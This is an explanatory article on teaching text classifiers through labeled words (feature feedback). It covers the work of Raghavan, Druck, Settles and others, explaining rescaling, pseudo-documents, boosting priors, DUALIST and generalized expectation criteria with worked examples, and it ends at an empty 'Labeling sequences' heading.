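# Labeled Features and Feature Feedback in Interactive Machine Learning

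## What it means to label a feature

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers learn from labeled examples. People read hundreds or thousands of documents and label each with its category, and an algorithm then fits a rule that reproduces their decisions. Feature feedback is another way to teach a classifier, in which people judge properties of the documents, most often single words. The motive was to save time, because reading documents is slow and people who know a subject already know much of its vocabulary.

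Suppose a program has to tell apart posts from two Usenet discussion groups, one on baseball and one on hockey. (Usenet was an early network of public message boards, and researchers have long used 20,000 posts from twenty of its groups as a test set.) A person can teach the program by reading and labeling five posts from each group. Some of the hockey posts may contain the word "puck", but the algorithm may or may not give that word much importance. The person can instead state directly that "puck" points to hockey. *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) uses this example and calls such a pairing of word and class a *labeled feature*. Both methods draw on the same knowledge, but the labeled posts mix it with everything else they contain, while the labeled feature states it separately and applies immediately to every post that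 contains "puck", including those nobody has read.

An *instance* is one item to classify, here one post. A *feature* is a measurable property of an instance, here the number of times a given word occurs in it. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, also counted pairs and triples of adjacent words, so that "power play" could be a feature in its own right. A post thus becomes a long list of counts x₁ … x_N, nearly all of them zero. A *linear classifier* holds one *weight* for each feature, multiplies every count by its weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and takes the sign of the total:

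f(x) = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b)

If a positive total means hockey, a good classifier has a large positive weight on "puck", a large negative weight on "inning" and one near zero on "the". Training finds the weights. Raghavan and colleagues used a linear classifier called a support vector machine, which uses the weights that leave the widest gap between the training documents of the two classes.

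*Unlabeled data* are posts that nobody has assigned to a class. They are usually plentiful because text is easier to collect than to read. In *active learning*, the system chooses which of these posts to show the annotator. *Uncertainty sampling*, a popular rule, picks the post whose class the current model predicts with the least confidence. For a linear classifier, this is the post whose total is closest to zero. Raghavan and colleagues started each run with one labeled document per class, then chose every further document this way, each time from a new random sample of 500.

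### Why a few labeled documents do not single out the words that matter

The difficulty is the large number of features. *InterActive Feature Selection* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2005) reports 33,718 in a single task, recognizing company-earnings stories among Reuters news articles. Ten labeled documents contain only a small part of such a vocabulary. They provide no evidence about words they don't contain, and "puck" could easily be one of those.

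Words that do occur in the labeled posts can seem informative by chance. Suppose "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with either sport, occurs in three of the ten posts. With five posts per class, the chance that all three belong to the same class is 20 in 120, or one in six. If three hundred such neutral words each occur in three posts, about fifty of them will occur only in baseball posts or only in hockey posts, and will look as informative as "puck" does when it occurs in three hockey posts. With only one labeled post per class, every word that occurs in one post and not in the other separates the two perfectly.

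According to Raghavan and colleagues, ordinary training starts weakly because the algorithm has so little evidence for preferring one feature to another that it has to spread its weights more or less evenly over many. More labels remove coincidental patterns, but slowly. After 50 documents picked by uncertainty sampling had been labeled, only about 35 percent of the top-ranked words were among the twenty best by the full set of labels, averaged over five tasks. Raghavan and colleagues also tried having a program discard unpromising words automatically, but saw tiny improvements or none. This is unsurprising, since ranking the words well takes the same labels that are in short supply.

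People can avoid this circularity because their knowledge of words comes from outside the dataset. One of the news collections in the 2006 experiments grouped stories by event, so Hurricane Mitch and Hurricane George were separate topics. The word "storm" occurred in 50 percent of the Mitch stories and 75 percent of the George stories, and "damage" occurred in 27 and 54 percent. Such words help to find stories about hurricanes but are much less useful for telling one hurricane from another. "Mitch" occurred in 42 percent of the Mitch stories and none of the George stories. A person would name that word immediately, while a classifier trained on a handful of stories could easily rely on "storm". This example is unusually easy, though, because the best feature is part of the category's name. For company earnings, some of the useful words were much less obvious.

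### Three questions about words

Researchers have collected feature feedback by asking people at least three different questions. The answers contain different information, and a training method built for one kind of answer cannot always use another.

In their user study, Raghavan and colleagues asked participants whether individual words were relevant to a classification task. For the baseball and hockey task, participants saw one feature at a time and were to mark it "Relevant" if it was more likely to occur in posts about one sport than in posts about the other. The instructions gave "banana" as an example of a word that helps identify neither. The only other option combined "not relevant" and "don't know". Marking "puck" as relevant therefore shows that the word separates the classes but not which class it indicates, so that information has to come from labeled documents.

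That makes the question easier to answer. One participant had no background in finance and kept confusing stories about earnings with stories about acquisitions, but she still did well at picking out useful words. To mark "shares" as relevant, she only had to judge that the word was likely to distinguish the categories, not decide whether it belonged to earnings.

A labeled feature in the strict sense is an annotator's answer to the question **"Which class does this word indicate?"** In Druck and colleagues' procedure, the annotator may also discard a word, as a sensible person would discard "the". This option matters more for words than for documents, because every post in the example belongs to one of the two groups, while most words belong to neither. Because each answer names a class, the answers can train a classifier without any labeled documents. But the question is also harder to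 answer, and the participant who mixed up earnings and acquisitions would presumably have struggled with it.

The answer also generalizes over all the documents that contain the word, including the occasional baseball post that mentions pucks, so it can only express a tendency. Druck and colleagues considered letting people state how strong the tendency is, but decided against it because they doubted that people could estimate such proportions accurately.

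A *rationale* is the set of words an annotator marks in a document to justify its label. Raghavan and colleagues (2006) describe this as the simplest form their system could take, with the annotator highlighting words or passages while reading a document to label it, but they did not test it. The judgment applies only to that document. In a post about a player's thirtieth goal of the season, a reader may well mark "goal" as a reason for the label "hockey" without holding that "goal" indicates hockey everywhere, since a baseball fan can write about a pitcher's goal for next year. The annotator sees each word in context, which some participants in the user study missed when they had to judge words in isolation. However, someone has to read the document first, so marking a rationale adds to the work of labeling the document and cannot save the time that labeling takes.

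Some of these answers can be safely converted into others. Someone who says that "puck" indicates hockey has also said that the word is relevant. Going from "relevant" to "indicates hockey" requires outside evidence. Treating a word that someone marked in a hockey post as a general sign of hockey is a guess, though often a decent one.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of labeling features appeared in document retrieval before it appeared in machine learning. In *relevance feedback*, which dates from the 1960s, a person types a query and marks the relevant documents among the first results, and the system adds words from those documents to the query. Croft and Das objected in *Experiments with Query Acquisition and Use in Document Retrieval Systems* (1990) that marking whole documents is a crude way to convey an interest, since a relevant document also contains many words unrelated to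 that interest.

Twenty students wrote queries for a collection of abstracts from a computing journal. They underlined the important words in their queries, ranked them on three levels, and filled in a table of related words along with the type of relation, such as synonym or broader term. Later they marked the interesting words in the documents they had judged relevant. Adding only these words to the query gave better results than adding every word from the same documents. Only 35 percent of the related words from the table occurred in the relevant documents that the system had available for feedback, so the students had supplied vocabulary that a small sample of documents would not have provided. Eleven of the twenty students reported some difficulty with the form, mostly with the table, and naming the type of relation was the hardest part.

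Researchers working on classifiers took up similar ideas about a decade later, apparently in several places at once. In *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into Boosting*, Schapire, Rochery and colleagues (2002) changed boosting, a method that combines many simple rules into one classifier, so that the result would fit both the labeled data and an expert's handwritten rules about words. Their method took in all the human knowledge at the beginning. Raghavan and colleagues later remarked that work of this type may have assumed a person trained in machine learning rather than an ordinary user sorting e-mail.

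Liu, Li and colleagues (2004), in *Text Classification by Labeling Words*, went further and used no labeled documents. They first asked people to supply representative words for each class from memory, but most could think of only a few. The full vocabulary, at tens of thousands of words, was too long to show them. So Liu and colleagues had a program rank the words by importance, without using class labels, and a person went down the top of the list and assigned words to classes. A word could go to more than one class. Two students and a researcher did this independently for groups of related newsgroups, with 5 to 30 words per class, and their choices differed little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the three agreed partly because they worked from the same ranking and most of the top words were obvious.

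Also in 2004, *Document Classification Through Interactive Supervision of Document and Term Labels*, by Godbole, Harpale and colleagues, presented HIClass, a labeling package that collects judgments on both documents and terms. Godbole and colleagues objected that people can supervise standard classifiers only by labeling whole documents. HIClass treats a term as a document one word long, so a person can label it like any other document. However, Raghavan and colleagues point out that the tests of term labeling involved no human annotators and showed little improvement over ordinary active learning on the one collection used.

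By 2005, researchers had several ways to feed word judgments into a classifier but very little data on the people who would make those judgments. They had not established how often an ordinary annotator picks the right words or how long it takes.

### The feature oracle

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, and one person's mistakes can hide the merits of a method. Researchers therefore often replace the person with a *feature oracle*, a simulated annotator that judges features by using the true labels of the whole dataset. The version of Raghavan and colleagues ranks features by information gain, which measures how much the presence or absence of a word reveals about the class:

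IG = Σ P(c, τ) · log ( P(c, τ) / (P(c) · P(τ)) )

Here c is the class, τ is 1 if the document contains the word and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all four combinations. To rank high, a word has to be both selective and reasonably frequent. For example, in a hypothetical collection of 1,000 baseball posts and 1,000 hockey posts, if "puck" occurs in 200 hockey posts and no baseball posts, its information gain is about 0.11 bits. A word that occurs in 600 hockey posts and 400 baseball posts gets about 0.03 bits, because it is common but barely selective. A player's surname that occurs in five hockey posts and nowhere else gets about 0.0025 bits, because it is perfectly selective but very rare.

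The oracle of Druck and colleagues answers the question about classes. It scores each word by the same quantity, here called mutual information, and accepts the word only if its score exceeds a threshold, the average score of the 100 · L most predictive words, where L is the number of classes. It then assigns the word to the class in which it occurs most often, and to any other class in which it occurs at least half as often. If "goal" occurred in 300 hockey posts and 160 baseball posts, it would get both labels. The threshold makes the oracle cautious, to imitate a user who knows only the most prominent words.

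An oracle of either type works from labels that a real project would not have, since the aim is to avoid collecting them. Raghavan and colleagues therefore treat their oracle results as a rough ceiling on what feature feedback could achieve, and reserve the word "teacher" for a real person. They illustrate the difference with "ct", which is highly predictive of earnings stories because it abbreviates "cents". The oracle ranks it near the top from the counts alone, but one participant in the user study marked it "not relevant/don't know" and realized what it meant only when she later read documents containing it.

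People miss features that are useful only because of the habits of a particular collection, and they differ in how cautious they are about marking a feature relevant. They also learn as they read, which an oracle with fixed answers does not capture. For this reason, Raghavan and colleagues preferred to mix questions about words with questions about documents, so that an annotator who had just seen "ct" in a story about dividends would have a second chance to recognize it.

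## Training on word labels by rescaling, artificial examples and priors

Standard training algorithms take labeled documents as input, so they can't directly use a statement such as "the word 'puck' indicates hockey." In the 2000s, researchers found several ways to supply such statements to existing classifiers. Some methods changed the input word counts, some added artificial training examples, and others set a prior on the model's word frequencies. These methods fail in different ways, largely because they make different assumptions about documents that contain a labeled word.

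### Rescaling the counts

The method of Raghavan and colleagues only requires people to mark features as relevant. Before training, it multiplies the counts of relevant features by 10 and leaves the other counts unchanged. A support vector machine then trains on the rescaled counts as usual.

If a support vector machine can separate the two classes, it picks the smallest weights that put every training document on the correct side with some room to spare:

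minimize ½ Σ wᵢ² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training document

Here y is the document's label, +1 or −1. Multiplying the count xᵢ by 10 gives a weight wᵢ on the new count the same effect as a weight of 10wᵢ on the old one. A weight equivalent to v on the old count of a relevant feature therefore adds v²/100 to the sum instead of v². Because this penalty is smaller, the algorithm tends to use relevant words to separate the classes.

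Raghavan and colleagues illustrate this with two documents and two features. The first document has counts (1, 2) and label +1, and the second has counts (2, 1) and label −1. Subtracting the second document's condition from the first gives −w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are (−1, 1). Both features matter equally. Now suppose the annotator marks the first feature as relevant. The documents become (10, 2) and (20, 1), the condition becomes −10w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the smallest solution is (−10, 1) multiplied by 2/101, or about (−0.198, 0.0198). On the original counts this amounts to (−1.98, 0.0198), so the first feature has a hundred times the influence of the second. (The paper prints different weights, (−0.599, 0.599) before rescaling and (0.043, −0.0043) after it. The second pair cannot be right, because it gives the negative document the higher total.)

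The annotator never said which class the first feature indicates. Its weight is negative because the feature occurs more often in the negative document. Inferring the class this way is risky with only a few labeled documents. If the one labeled baseball post mentions a "goal" and the one labeled hockey post does not, marking "goal" as relevant produces a large weight in the wrong direction. Rescaling also does nothing for a word that occurs in no labeled document, because multiplying zero by ten gives zero. If an annotator marks "puck" before any labeled post contains it, the mark has no effect until one does.

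Multiplying the other counts by 0 instead of 1 would delete those words. Raghavan and colleagues did this in their oracle experiments, and in all 42 classification tasks some reduced vocabulary beat the full one when there were few labeled documents. With 1,000 labeled documents, the full vocabulary did better. They kept the factor of 1 for human annotators, who overlook useful words. They chose the factor of 10 somewhat arbitrarily, after a quick test on three topics.

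In a later version, Raghavan and Allan (2007, *An InterActive Algorithm For Asking And Incorporating Feature Feedback into Support Vector Machines*) also shrank or stretched every document to the same length after rescaling it, where the squared length is the sum of the squared word counts. In a post of 100 different words that each occur once, a single relevant word makes up 1 percent of the squared length before rescaling and about 50 percent after.

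### Adding artificial examples

Other methods become possible if the annotator also names the class. Godbole and colleagues had treated a term as a document one word long, and Raghavan and Allan adapted this idea to support vector machines. For "puck", they added a *pseudo-document* with the value r for that word, zero for all others and the label "hockey". Leaving aside the constant b, the training condition for this example requires the weight on "puck" to be at least 1/r, so a small r forces a large weight. Raghavan and Allan used r = 10, which requires a weight of only 0.1. They also set a low penalty for violating these conditions. If the penalty for violating a labeled document's condition by some amount is C, the penalty for violating the condition of one of k pseudo-documents by the same amount is C/k, so all the labeled words together count for about as much as one document.

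Pseudo-documents encode very weak assumptions about real documents. They imply that a post containing only the word "puck" would be about hockey, but in a 200-word post the other words can easily outweigh it. They also provide no information about unlabeled words.

Raghavan and Allan's other method makes a stronger assumption, that an unlabeled document containing a labeled word probably belongs to that word's class. The program compares each unlabeled document with the list of words for each class, then adds the document to the training data as an example of that class. The document gets a *soft label*, meaning that the penalty for misclassifying it is C times the similarity. The program uses cosine similarity, which, if each word occurs once, is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. If the annotator has listed four hockey words and a post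 of 100 different words contains two of them, the similarity is 2/√400 = 0.1. An error on this post is penalized a tenth as much as an error on a post that a person has labeled. However, there may be hundreds of such posts, and other words in them, such as "goalie" and "rink", gain weight without anyone having labeled them.

The idea came from Wu and Srihari, who introduced the weighted-margin support vector machine in 2004. It gives each training document a confidence value, which determines how far from the boundary the document should lie and how heavily training penalizes an error on it. They applied the weighting to whole documents and did not use one-word pseudo-documents.

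Raghavan and Allan compared the methods on Reuters news categories, using 12 labeled documents and an oracle's judgments of the words. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a category's documents that the classifier finds with the share of its selections that are correct.

| Use of the word labels | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.420 |
| Pseudo-documents | 0.433 |
| Rescaling | 0.553 |
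| Soft labels | 0.592 |
| Rescaling and pseudo-documents | 0.577 |
| Soft labels and pseudo-documents | 0.597 |
| Rescaling and soft labels | 0.638 |
| All three | 0.651 |

In all these runs, half of the documents chosen for labeling were the ones the classifier ranked highest, which was a poor choice without word labels. Pure uncertainty sampling reached 0.516 without word labels and 0.661 with all three methods. Raghavan and Allan had tuned the settings for the combined system, so the single methods might do somewhat better with their own settings. The ranking of the methods still makes sense, because soft labels are the only one of the three that uses unlabeled documents, which can help a lot when only 12 documents are labeled.

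Support vector machines separate two classes, so to handle more topics Raghavan and Allan trained one classifier per topic to separate it from everything else. Few words indicate "everything else", and over 60 news topics their oracle found about 12 positive words per topic and almost no negative ones. A paid annotator marked 29 words per topic as negative, including "president" and "america" for a topic on the Nobel Prizes. Ignoring these negative labels gave a slightly better F1 than using them, 0.316 against 0.297.

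### An expert's rule in boosting

Schapire and colleagues had earlier arrived at a similar construction for boosting. An expert first writes a rule p(x) that gives every document a guessed probability of belonging to the class, such as 0.9 for hockey if the post contains "puck". Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, gives the quantity that training minimizes:

Σ ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + η Σ RE(p(x) ‖ q(x)), where q(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

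f(x) is the classifier's total for the document, and q(x) is the probability computed from that total. The first sum penalizes disagreement with the labels. RE is the relative entropy, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart, so the second sum penalizes disagreement with the expert. η sets the balance between the two sums.

Writing out the relative entropy shows what the expert's rule does to the training data:

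RE(p ‖ q) = p · ln(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + e^(f)) + a term that does not depend on f

The two logarithms are the ordinary penalties for a document labeled +1 and a document labeled −1, so training with the rule is the same as adding two copies of each document, one labeled "hockey" with weight 0.9η and one labeled "baseball" with weight 0.1η. The patent on the method, *Spoken language understanding that incorporates prior knowledge into boosting* (Alshawi, DiFabrizzio and colleagues, 2008), therefore describes a training set three times its original size. Boosting algorithms can easily handle these weighted copies because they already reweight the training documents in every round.

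An expert can thus state how strongly a word indicates a class, which rescaling and pseudo-documents do not allow. But the rule must give a probability for every document, including those without any keyword. Even a neutral-looking 0.5 pulls predictions toward uncertainty on posts that the labels alone might have settled. Because both sums grow with the number of training documents, a bad rule keeps its influence as labels accumulate unless someone lowers η. This is partly intentional, because Schapire did not want the data to overwhelm human judgment entirely. *Boosting with prior knowledge for call classification* (2005) reports that expert knowledge substantially improved classification on four datasets.

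### Starting beliefs about word frequencies

A *naive Bayes* classifier works from the probability of each word in each class. It treats a document as a series of independent draws from these probabilities and computes

P(class | document) ∝ P(class) × the product of P(word | class) over all words in the document

The probabilities normally come from counting words in labeled documents. A labeled feature can change them directly, without any artificial documents.

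Melville, Gryc and Lawrence (2009) did this for sentiment analysis, the task of telling positive from negative opinions, where lists of positive and negative words already existed. Their method, *pooling multinomials*, builds one set of word probabilities from the labeled documents and another from the labeled words, and takes a weighted average. Melville and Sindhwani (2009), in *Active Dual Supervision*, weighted the two sets equally to keep the choice of weight from affecting their comparisons. With p positive words, n negative words and a vocabulary of m words, the word-based set is:

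- a labeled word in its own class: 1 / (p + n)
- a labeled word in the other class: 1 / (r(p + n)), with r = 100
- an unlabeled word in the positive class: n(1 − 1/r) / ((p + n)(m − p − n))
- an unlabeled word in the negative class: the same, with p in place of the first n

The formulas assume that a positive word is a hundred times as frequent in positive documents as in negative ones. They cover only two classes, because each labeled word counts for one class and against the other.

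They also give strange results when the lists are short or uneven. With one labeled word per class, the word-based probabilities imply that half the words in a positive document are that word. With twice as many positive as negative words, every unlabeled word becomes twice as likely in a negative document, so a long neutral review would look negative. Averaging with the document-based probabilities reduces both effects but does not remove them. The method suits a large, balanced sentiment dictionary better than the few words an annotator might enter in the first minute.

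DUALIST, the annotation tool that Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, introduced for labeling both documents and words, has a simpler rule. Naive Bayes classifiers usually add one imaginary occurrence of every word to every class, so that a word missing from the labeled documents does not get a probability of zero. DUALIST adds another α imaginary occurrences when the annotator has tied the word to the class:

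P(word | class) = (imaginary occurrences + real occurrences) / total for the class

Settles used α = 50. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, one labeled word per class ("puck" for hockey and "inning" for baseball) and no labeled documents, each class has 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 imaginary occurrences. The probability of "puck" is 51/1050 in hockey and 1/1050 in baseball, so each "puck" in a post multiplies the odds of hockey by 51. If the two classes are equally likely beforehand, a post that contains "puck" once and no other labeled word has a hockey probability of 51/52, or 98 percent.

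This works for any number of classes, and a word can belong to more than one. "Score" can count for both baseball and hockey in a task that also includes groups about religion or computers. Uneven lists still cause the same problem, but in a milder form. If an annotator labels ten hockey words and one baseball word, the totals are 1,500 for hockey and 1,050 for baseball, and every unlabeled word lowers the odds of hockey by a factor of 0.7 until real documents dilute the effect.

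### One pass over the unlabeled documents

The imaginary occurrences affect only labeled words. To reach the rest of the vocabulary, DUALIST runs one round of *expectation-maximization*, a procedure that alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model to those estimates. The program first builds a classifier from the imaginary occurrences alone and uses it to give every unlabeled document a probability for each class. It then recounts the words, giving each labeled document full weight and each unlabeled document a weight of 0.1, divided among the classes according to its probabilities.

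Suppose the unlabeled word "goalie" occurs 60 times in unlabeled posts, always in posts that contain "puck" once and no other labeled word. Each of these posts has a 98 percent probability of being about hockey. The second count adds 60 × 0.1 × 0.98, or about 5.9, occurrences of "goalie" to hockey and about 0.1 to baseball. Each class already had one imaginary occurrence, so the totals are about 6.9 and 1.1, and "goalie" now multiplies the odds of hockey by about six. Posts without labeled words count equally toward both classes.

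Settles left the labeled documents out of the first step because early in a session they are too few to give good guesses. The procedure stopped after one round for speed, since running it to the end took four to ten rounds and rarely improved accuracy.

With ten oracle-chosen words per class and no labeled documents, the single pass raised accuracy from 90.5 to 96.9 percent on baseball and hockey, and from 50.1 to 70.7 percent on all twenty newsgroups. On a collection of university web pages, it added only 0.3 points. Pooling multinomials with the same pass came within 1.5 points of DUALIST's method on the four two-class tasks. How the word probabilities were set therefore mattered much less than whether unlabeled documents were used, as in Raghavan and Allan's comparison. With ten words per class, DUALIST's method was also more accurate than training with generalized expectation criteria,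 which constrain a model's average predictions.

### Ambiguous, overlapping and weak words

An annotator who labels "goal" as a hockey word will be wrong about some baseball posts, and labeled documents correct this error at different rates depending on the method. In the 1,000-word example, suppose the labeled documents contain "goal" 20 times in each class, with equal totals. DUALIST's factor falls from 51 to 71/21, or about 3.4, and after 200 occurrences in each class it is only 1.25. Pooling multinomials with equal weights gives the documents the same influence however many are labeled, so if "goal" makes up 0.2 percent of the words in both classes, the factor stays near 72. With 500 labeled words per class it would be about 1.5, because each labeled word then has a much smaller share of the probability.

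Methods that use unlabeled documents can also spread a mistake. In one news collection, translation software had turned "Nobel" into "promises bell", so "bell" was a useful word for finding stories about the Nobel Prizes. But under soft labeling, a story that mentions a bell for any other reason also becomes a weak example of the topic, and so the classifier links the story's other words to the topic too. DUALIST's pass over the unlabeled documents has the same weakness.

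Words that occur together are a particular problem for naive Bayes. If an annotator ties both "Stanley" and "Cup" to hockey, a single mention of the Stanley Cup multiplies the odds of hockey by 51 × 51 = 2,601, although the second word adds almost no information. That mention can outweigh everything else in a post about baseball. The model's prediction also becomes very confident, so uncertainty sampling is unlikely to pick the post for labeling. A support vector machine is less vulnerable because it fits all the weights together and tends to divide the weight between words that always occur together. Soft labels are less vulnerable than naive Bayes but more so than a support vector machine, since two matching words raise a post's similarity without multiplying it.

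DUALIST also gives weak words the same α as strong ones. The exact value is not critical, since accuracy was fairly stable for α below 100. But when Settles increased the oracle-labeled words from 10 to 100, accuracy fell on the Reuters news categories, though it rose on the three other collections. The oracle had run out of good words and was labeling "south" as a sign of acquisitions and "proven" as a sign of gold, and each got the same 50 imaginary occurrences as the best word in its category. The model would allow a separate α for each word, but Settles did not test this. He expected real annotators to label the few words they felt confident about and then switch to documents.

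## Training on word labels with generalized expectation criteria

The methods described so far convert a labeled word into input for an existing training algorithm, such as a larger word count or an artificial document. In 2007, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst proposed changing the training objective instead and leaving the data unchanged. Their method penalizes a model if its average predictions on unlabeled documents differ from what a person expects. For example, a person might expect 90 percent of the posts containing "puck" to be about hockey.

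### A score on average predictions

McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, give the general form. A *generalized expectation (GE) criterion* is a term that training adds to its objective:

G( E[h(x, y)] )

Here x is a document, y is its class, and h is any quantity that depends on the two. E is the average of h over a set of documents, computed with the model's class probabilities because the true classes are unknown. G turns this average into a score.

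For "puck", let h be 1 if a post is about hockey and 0 otherwise, and average the model's expected value of h over the unlabeled posts that contain the word. If there are four such posts and the model gives them hockey probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.6. G could measure how far this average is from a target. It could also be zero whenever the average is above a threshold, which would suit a person who expects at least 70 percent of the documents containing "ice" to be about ice hockey.

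McCallum and colleagues argue that people can state such expectations more safely than they can set a model's weights. Suppose a classifier keeps making the same mistake and a developer raises one weight by hand to correct it. Training had balanced that weight against all the others, so the change can cause errors on documents the developer never looked at. With a GE criterion, the developer states the result the model should produce, and training readjusts all the weights together.

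### The objective for labeled words

Druck and colleagues applied this idea to multinomial logistic regression, which computes one total per class and converts the totals into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(Σ θ_yj x_j) / the sum of the same expression over all classes

θ_yj is the weight of word j for class y. With two classes, only the difference between a word's two weights matters, and the model reduces to a linear classifier that converts its total into a probability by the same formula as the boosting method. Training maximizes

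O = − Σ D(p̂_k ‖ p̃_k) − Σ θ_yj² / (2σ²)

The first sum has one term for each labeled word k. The reference distribution p̂_k is the class proportions that the label implies, and p̃_k is the average of the model's predictions over the unlabeled documents that contain word k. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the same as the relative entropy in the boosting method. The second sum, a Gaussian prior, penalizes large weights.

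If the reference distribution for "puck" is 90 percent hockey and the model's average is 60 percent, the term is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats

A model with all weights at zero predicts 50 percent and gets a penalty of 0.37 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The penalty falls to 0.04 at 80 percent and to zero at 90, then rises to 0.14 at 99 percent. Training therefore also discourages a model from putting nearly every "puck" post in hockey.

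The penalty depends only on the average, so it is zero whether the model gives each of ten "puck" posts a hockey probability of 0.9 or gives nine of them a probability of 1 and the tenth a probability of 0. If the tenth post is full of words such as "inning", the model can therefore correctly classify it as baseball without a penalty. Schapire and colleagues' boosting method would penalize the model for that post, because it compares each document's prediction with the expert's rule separately.

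### Setting the reference distribution

Annotators tie a word such as "puck" to hockey without giving a percentage, so Druck and colleagues assigned percentages using a rule from Schapire and colleagues. The rule divides 90 percent equally among the classes the annotator named and 10 percent equally among the others. With all twenty newsgroups as classes, "puck" gets 90 percent for hockey and about 0.5 percent for each of the other nineteen. If the annotator ties "score" to both baseball and hockey, each gets 45 percent. The rule doesn't cover a word tied to both classes in a two-class task, because there is no other class to receive the remaining 10 percent.

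The second method uses voting. Each labeled word in a document counts as one vote for each of its classes, and the vote shares become the document's provisional class proportions. The reference distribution for "puck" is the average of these proportions over the documents that contain it. For example, suppose that 80 of 100 "puck" posts contain only hockey words from the list, and that the only listed words in the other 20 are "puck" and one baseball word. The hockey share is then (80 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 100, or again 90 percent. Unlike the fixed rule, voting can give a word a lower share for its own class if it often appears in documents with listed words from other classes.

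These estimates can be quite rough. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, tested the effect of errors on a simpler GE criterion that constrains only the overall class proportions. The task was to recognize names in news text, where 84 percent of the items belonged to one class. Setting this proportion to 80 percent hardly changed the system's accuracy, and setting it to 61 percent lowered accuracy only slightly. But this test used a single expectation covering all the data, so it does not show how much harm many wrong word-level expectations would do.

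### How unlabeled words gain weight

The gradient shows how each weight affects the objective. With two classes, let w_j be word j's hockey weight minus its baseball weight, let q(x) be the predicted hockey probability of post x, and let p̂ and p̃ be the hockey shares in the two distributions. The derivative given by Druck and colleagues then simplifies, and the "puck" term pushes w_j upward by

(p̂ − p̃) / (p̃(1 − p̃)) × the average of q(x)(1 − q(x)) · x_j over the "puck" posts

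The first factor is the same for every word and is zero once the average prediction matches the target. The second factor depends on how often word j occurs in posts that contain "puck". Posts with an uncertain class get more weight, because q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5.

If all weights start at zero, every q is 0.5 and the expression becomes 0.4 times the word's average count in the "puck" posts. Suppose "puck" occurs once in each of 100 posts and "goal" occurs once in 60 of them. The push is 0.40 for "puck" and 0.24 for "goal", even though no one has labeled "goal". A word that never occurs in a post with "puck" gets no push.

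However, a common word such as "the", with eight occurrences per post, gets a push of 3.2 toward hockey. Labeled words for the other class correct this. If the annotator has tied "inning" to baseball, the term for "inning" pushes every word in the posts that contain it toward baseball. The two pushes on "the" cancel if it is equally common in both sets of posts, while "goal" keeps most of its hockey weight because it rarely appears in posts with "inning". If the annotator labels words for only one class, this correction is missing.

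Many different sets of weights can satisfy the constraints, since a model has thousands of weights and perhaps fifty labeled words. The Gaussian prior determines which set training favors by penalizing the squares of the weights. A single weight of 2 gets the same penalty as a hundred weights of 0.2, even though those add up to 20. Spreading the weight over "puck" and the words that occur with it therefore gives a much smaller penalty than putting it all on "puck".

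This effect is strong at σ = 1, the setting used in all the 2008 experiments. Suppose "puck" is the only labeled word, occurs once in each post that contains it, and is the only word whose weight can change. Training then gives an average prediction of about 63 percent hockey for those posts, because a larger weight would add more to one penalty than it took off the other. If nine other words with adjustable weights also occur once in each of those posts, the average rises to about 82 percent.

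### What the unlabeled words contribute

Druck and colleagues compared GE with three simpler methods on nine text classification tasks. The first was voting, which assigned each document to the class with the most labeled words in it. The second used these votes to label the unlabeled documents and then trained an ordinary classifier on them. The third, "labeled only", trained with GE but did not allow weights on unlabeled words. An oracle chose and labeled the words. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores.

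GE had the highest macro-F1 on seven of the nine tasks. It came third of four in separating posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs, although the four scores were within 0.011 of each other. On web pages of financial and healthcare companies, counting votes scored 0.653 and GE scored 0.583. GE was also best or tied for best on seven tasks when the oracle labeled words from a list made by clustering the unlabeled documents. This list produced far fewer usable words.

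The "labeled only" comparison isolates the contribution of unlabeled words like "goal". Both versions use the same constraints and unlabeled documents, but only the full version can use words without labels.

| Task | Labeled words (average) | Labeled only | Full GE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball/hockey | 50 | 0.939 | 0.954 |
| Baseball/hockey | 10.8 | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Medicine/space | 50 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
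| Medicine/space | 14.3 | 0.867 | 0.927 |
| University web pages (WebKB) | 88.8 | 0.745 | 0.774 |
| University web pages (WebKB) | 17.5 | 0.593 | 0.615 |
| Twenty newsgroups | 494.4 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Twenty newsgroups | 269.6 | 0.585 | 0.667 |

On the three newsgroup tasks, the gain was larger with the shorter lists. This makes sense because with fewer labeled words, more posts contain none of them, and a model without weights for other words has no basis for classifying those posts. The university web pages did not follow this pattern.

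GE also did well against the methods in the previous section. Schapire and colleagues published 138 labeled words for the twenty newsgroups. Using only these words, their handwritten model had an error rate of 64 percent and GE had 49 percent. Boosting needed between 400 and 800 labeled documents to match GE, although it could also use word sequences and GE used only single words. In an informal comparison on the same newsgroups, GE had a macro-F1 of 0.477 and Raghavan and Allan's support vector machines had 0.354, even though their system also used 12 labeled documents.

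The results depended on the setup, though. *Reducing Annotation Effort using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2007), an earlier version of the work, reports that GE scored 0.54 on the twenty newsgroups with 1,000 labeled words, while ordinary training on documents labeled by votes scored 0.57. That version set the reference distributions by voting and chose the words by a different measure. GE was well ahead in the 2008 version, which used the 90 percent rule and about half as many words.

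### Labeling sequences

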